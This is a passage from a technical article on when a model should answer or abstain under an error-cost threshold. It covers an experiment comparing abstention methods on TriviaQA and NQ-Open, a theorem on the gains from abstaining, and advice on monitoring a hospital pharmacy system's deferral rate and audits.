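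As an alternative that takes little compute, they asked the original model whether its own answer was true and recalibrated the resulting probability on 500 questions. They trained and calibrated everything on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They then tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions from another source.

The scores below are per 1,000 questions, averaged over the two thresholds. A right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule on a different scale.

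| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong, among those | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong, among those | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −23 |
| Recalibrated self-check | 20.2% | 23.0% | +24 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −31 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +42 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −12 |
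| Always abstain | 0% | none answered | 0 | 0% | none answered | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the self-check and made fewer errors. Most of the extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where the self-check answered only 2 of 2,000 questions. At the 0.65 threshold, the two answered about the same share of questions, but the selector's error rate was 16%, compared with 23% for the self-check.

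On NQ-Open, the selector beat the self-check on average but lost to always abstaining. It still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65 for the self-check. Its probabilities were the larger problem. At a threshold of 0.85, at most 15% of its answers should have been wrong, but 34% were. Terven and colleagues had kept the calibration from TriviaQA to see whether it would transfer, and some labelled NQ-Open questions might have corrected it. Calibration may not carry over to new data, which is also why a hospital shouldn't take its threshold from another hospital.

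Part of the failure came from the grading, which accepted only answers that matched a reference list. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Correcting those grades raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to about −4, close enough to zero that the true value could be positive or negative.

The results for reinforcement learning were inconclusive because they varied a lot between repeated training runs. The method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average. If all of them are answers, a right one scores 1 more than a wrong one at any threshold, so the comparison gives no information about the penalty for errors. The model can learn that penalty only from questions where some responses are abstentions and others are answers. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this caused the weak results,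 and their training was small in scale.

### How much abstention can help a learner

Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, proved how much abstention can improve learning under this scoring rule. With two labels and no ambiguous cases, a learner receives n labelled examples and a class of rules that contains the true one, such as all cut-offs on a single measurement. Jiang compares the best learner that may abstain with the best one that must answer. Each learner's loss is its expected shortfall from a perfect score, under the rule and inputs worst for it.

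The result depends on K = 1/(1 − t), which is the cost of an error divided by the cost of waiting. In the pharmacy, K is 20.

- When t is at most 1/2, abstention brings no gain, which matches the limit in the pricing rule for two labels.
- When t is above 1/2, abstention divides the worst-case loss by a factor between 1 and K/2. The factor is therefore at most 2 at t = 0.75, 5 at t = 0.9 and 10 in the pharmacy.

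Where the factor falls within that range depends on the class of rules:

| What the learner has to find | Pharmacy example | Gain from abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| A separate answer for every case | Each pair of drugs is safe or unsafe, with no general pattern | K/2 |
| A cut-off on one measurement | Doses above some limit are faulty | Grows in proportion to K |
| One decisive feature among many | A single field on the form determines the answer | Grows like the logarithm of K |
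| A range for each of several measurements | An order is correct if age, weight and dose are each within some range | Stays small |
| A default with a few exceptions | All pairs of drugs are safe except three | Less than 2 |

The last three rows apply when there are many training examples compared with K. With very few examples, the gain is roughly proportional to K for every class.

In the first row, each pair of drugs has its own answer. In the worst case, an unseen pair is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so guessing has an expected cost of K/2, and abstaining has a cost of 1. In the last row, nearly all pairs are safe, so "safe" is a good guess for an unseen pair. In the worst case, each unseen pair has a chance of about 1 − t of being an exception. This is the break-even error rate, so answering "safe" has about the same expected cost as abstaining.

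The theorem is a reason not to expect the same benefit from abstention on every task, even when the prices are identical. But when the worst-case gain is small, the gain in practice can still be larger, because real inputs are seldom the worst possible ones and Jiang's setting leaves out ambiguous orders, which are often the best ones to hold.

### What to monitor in use

A threshold that was right in January may be wrong by June. The hospital can check it with three kinds of records.

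The first measure is the deferral rate, the share of orders the software holds, which needs no labels and is available the same day. If the software normally holds 100 of 1,000 orders, chance alone would rarely push the number above 130. A jump may mean a faulty form or a new drug. A sudden fall is also worth investigating, because the software may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. The hospital should track the rate separately for each ward and drug, since a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. A steady rate doesn't prove the software is safe, because confident errors may increase without changing the rate.

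Finding those errors requires an audit of orders the software released. Suppose a pharmacist checks 20 a day, chosen at random, and the normal error rate is 1%. The audit will find one or two errors in a typical week. If the hospital investigates whenever there are five or more, it will have a false alarm in about 1% of weeks. If the error rate rises to 5%, the hospital has a better than 80% chance of noticing within a week. In the meantime, nearly 900 unchecked orders leave the pharmacy each day, so errors that could kill someone need an automatic check as well.

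The hospital can also use the audited orders as new data for choosing the threshold. The pharmacist labels every held order but only 20 of the 900 released ones, so the hospital has to count each audited order 45 times when it recalculates its costs.

For each held order, the third record gives how long it took, what the pharmacist decided, and whether the delay or the decision harmed anyone. The hospital can use these figures to check whether w is still 5. If a staff shortage raises w to 10, the break-even error rate doubles to 10% and the software should hold fewer orders. The hospital should also check the held orders that scored just below the threshold. If the software labeled 98% of them correctly, the threshold is too strict, and if it labeled only 80% correctly, the threshold is probably too loose.
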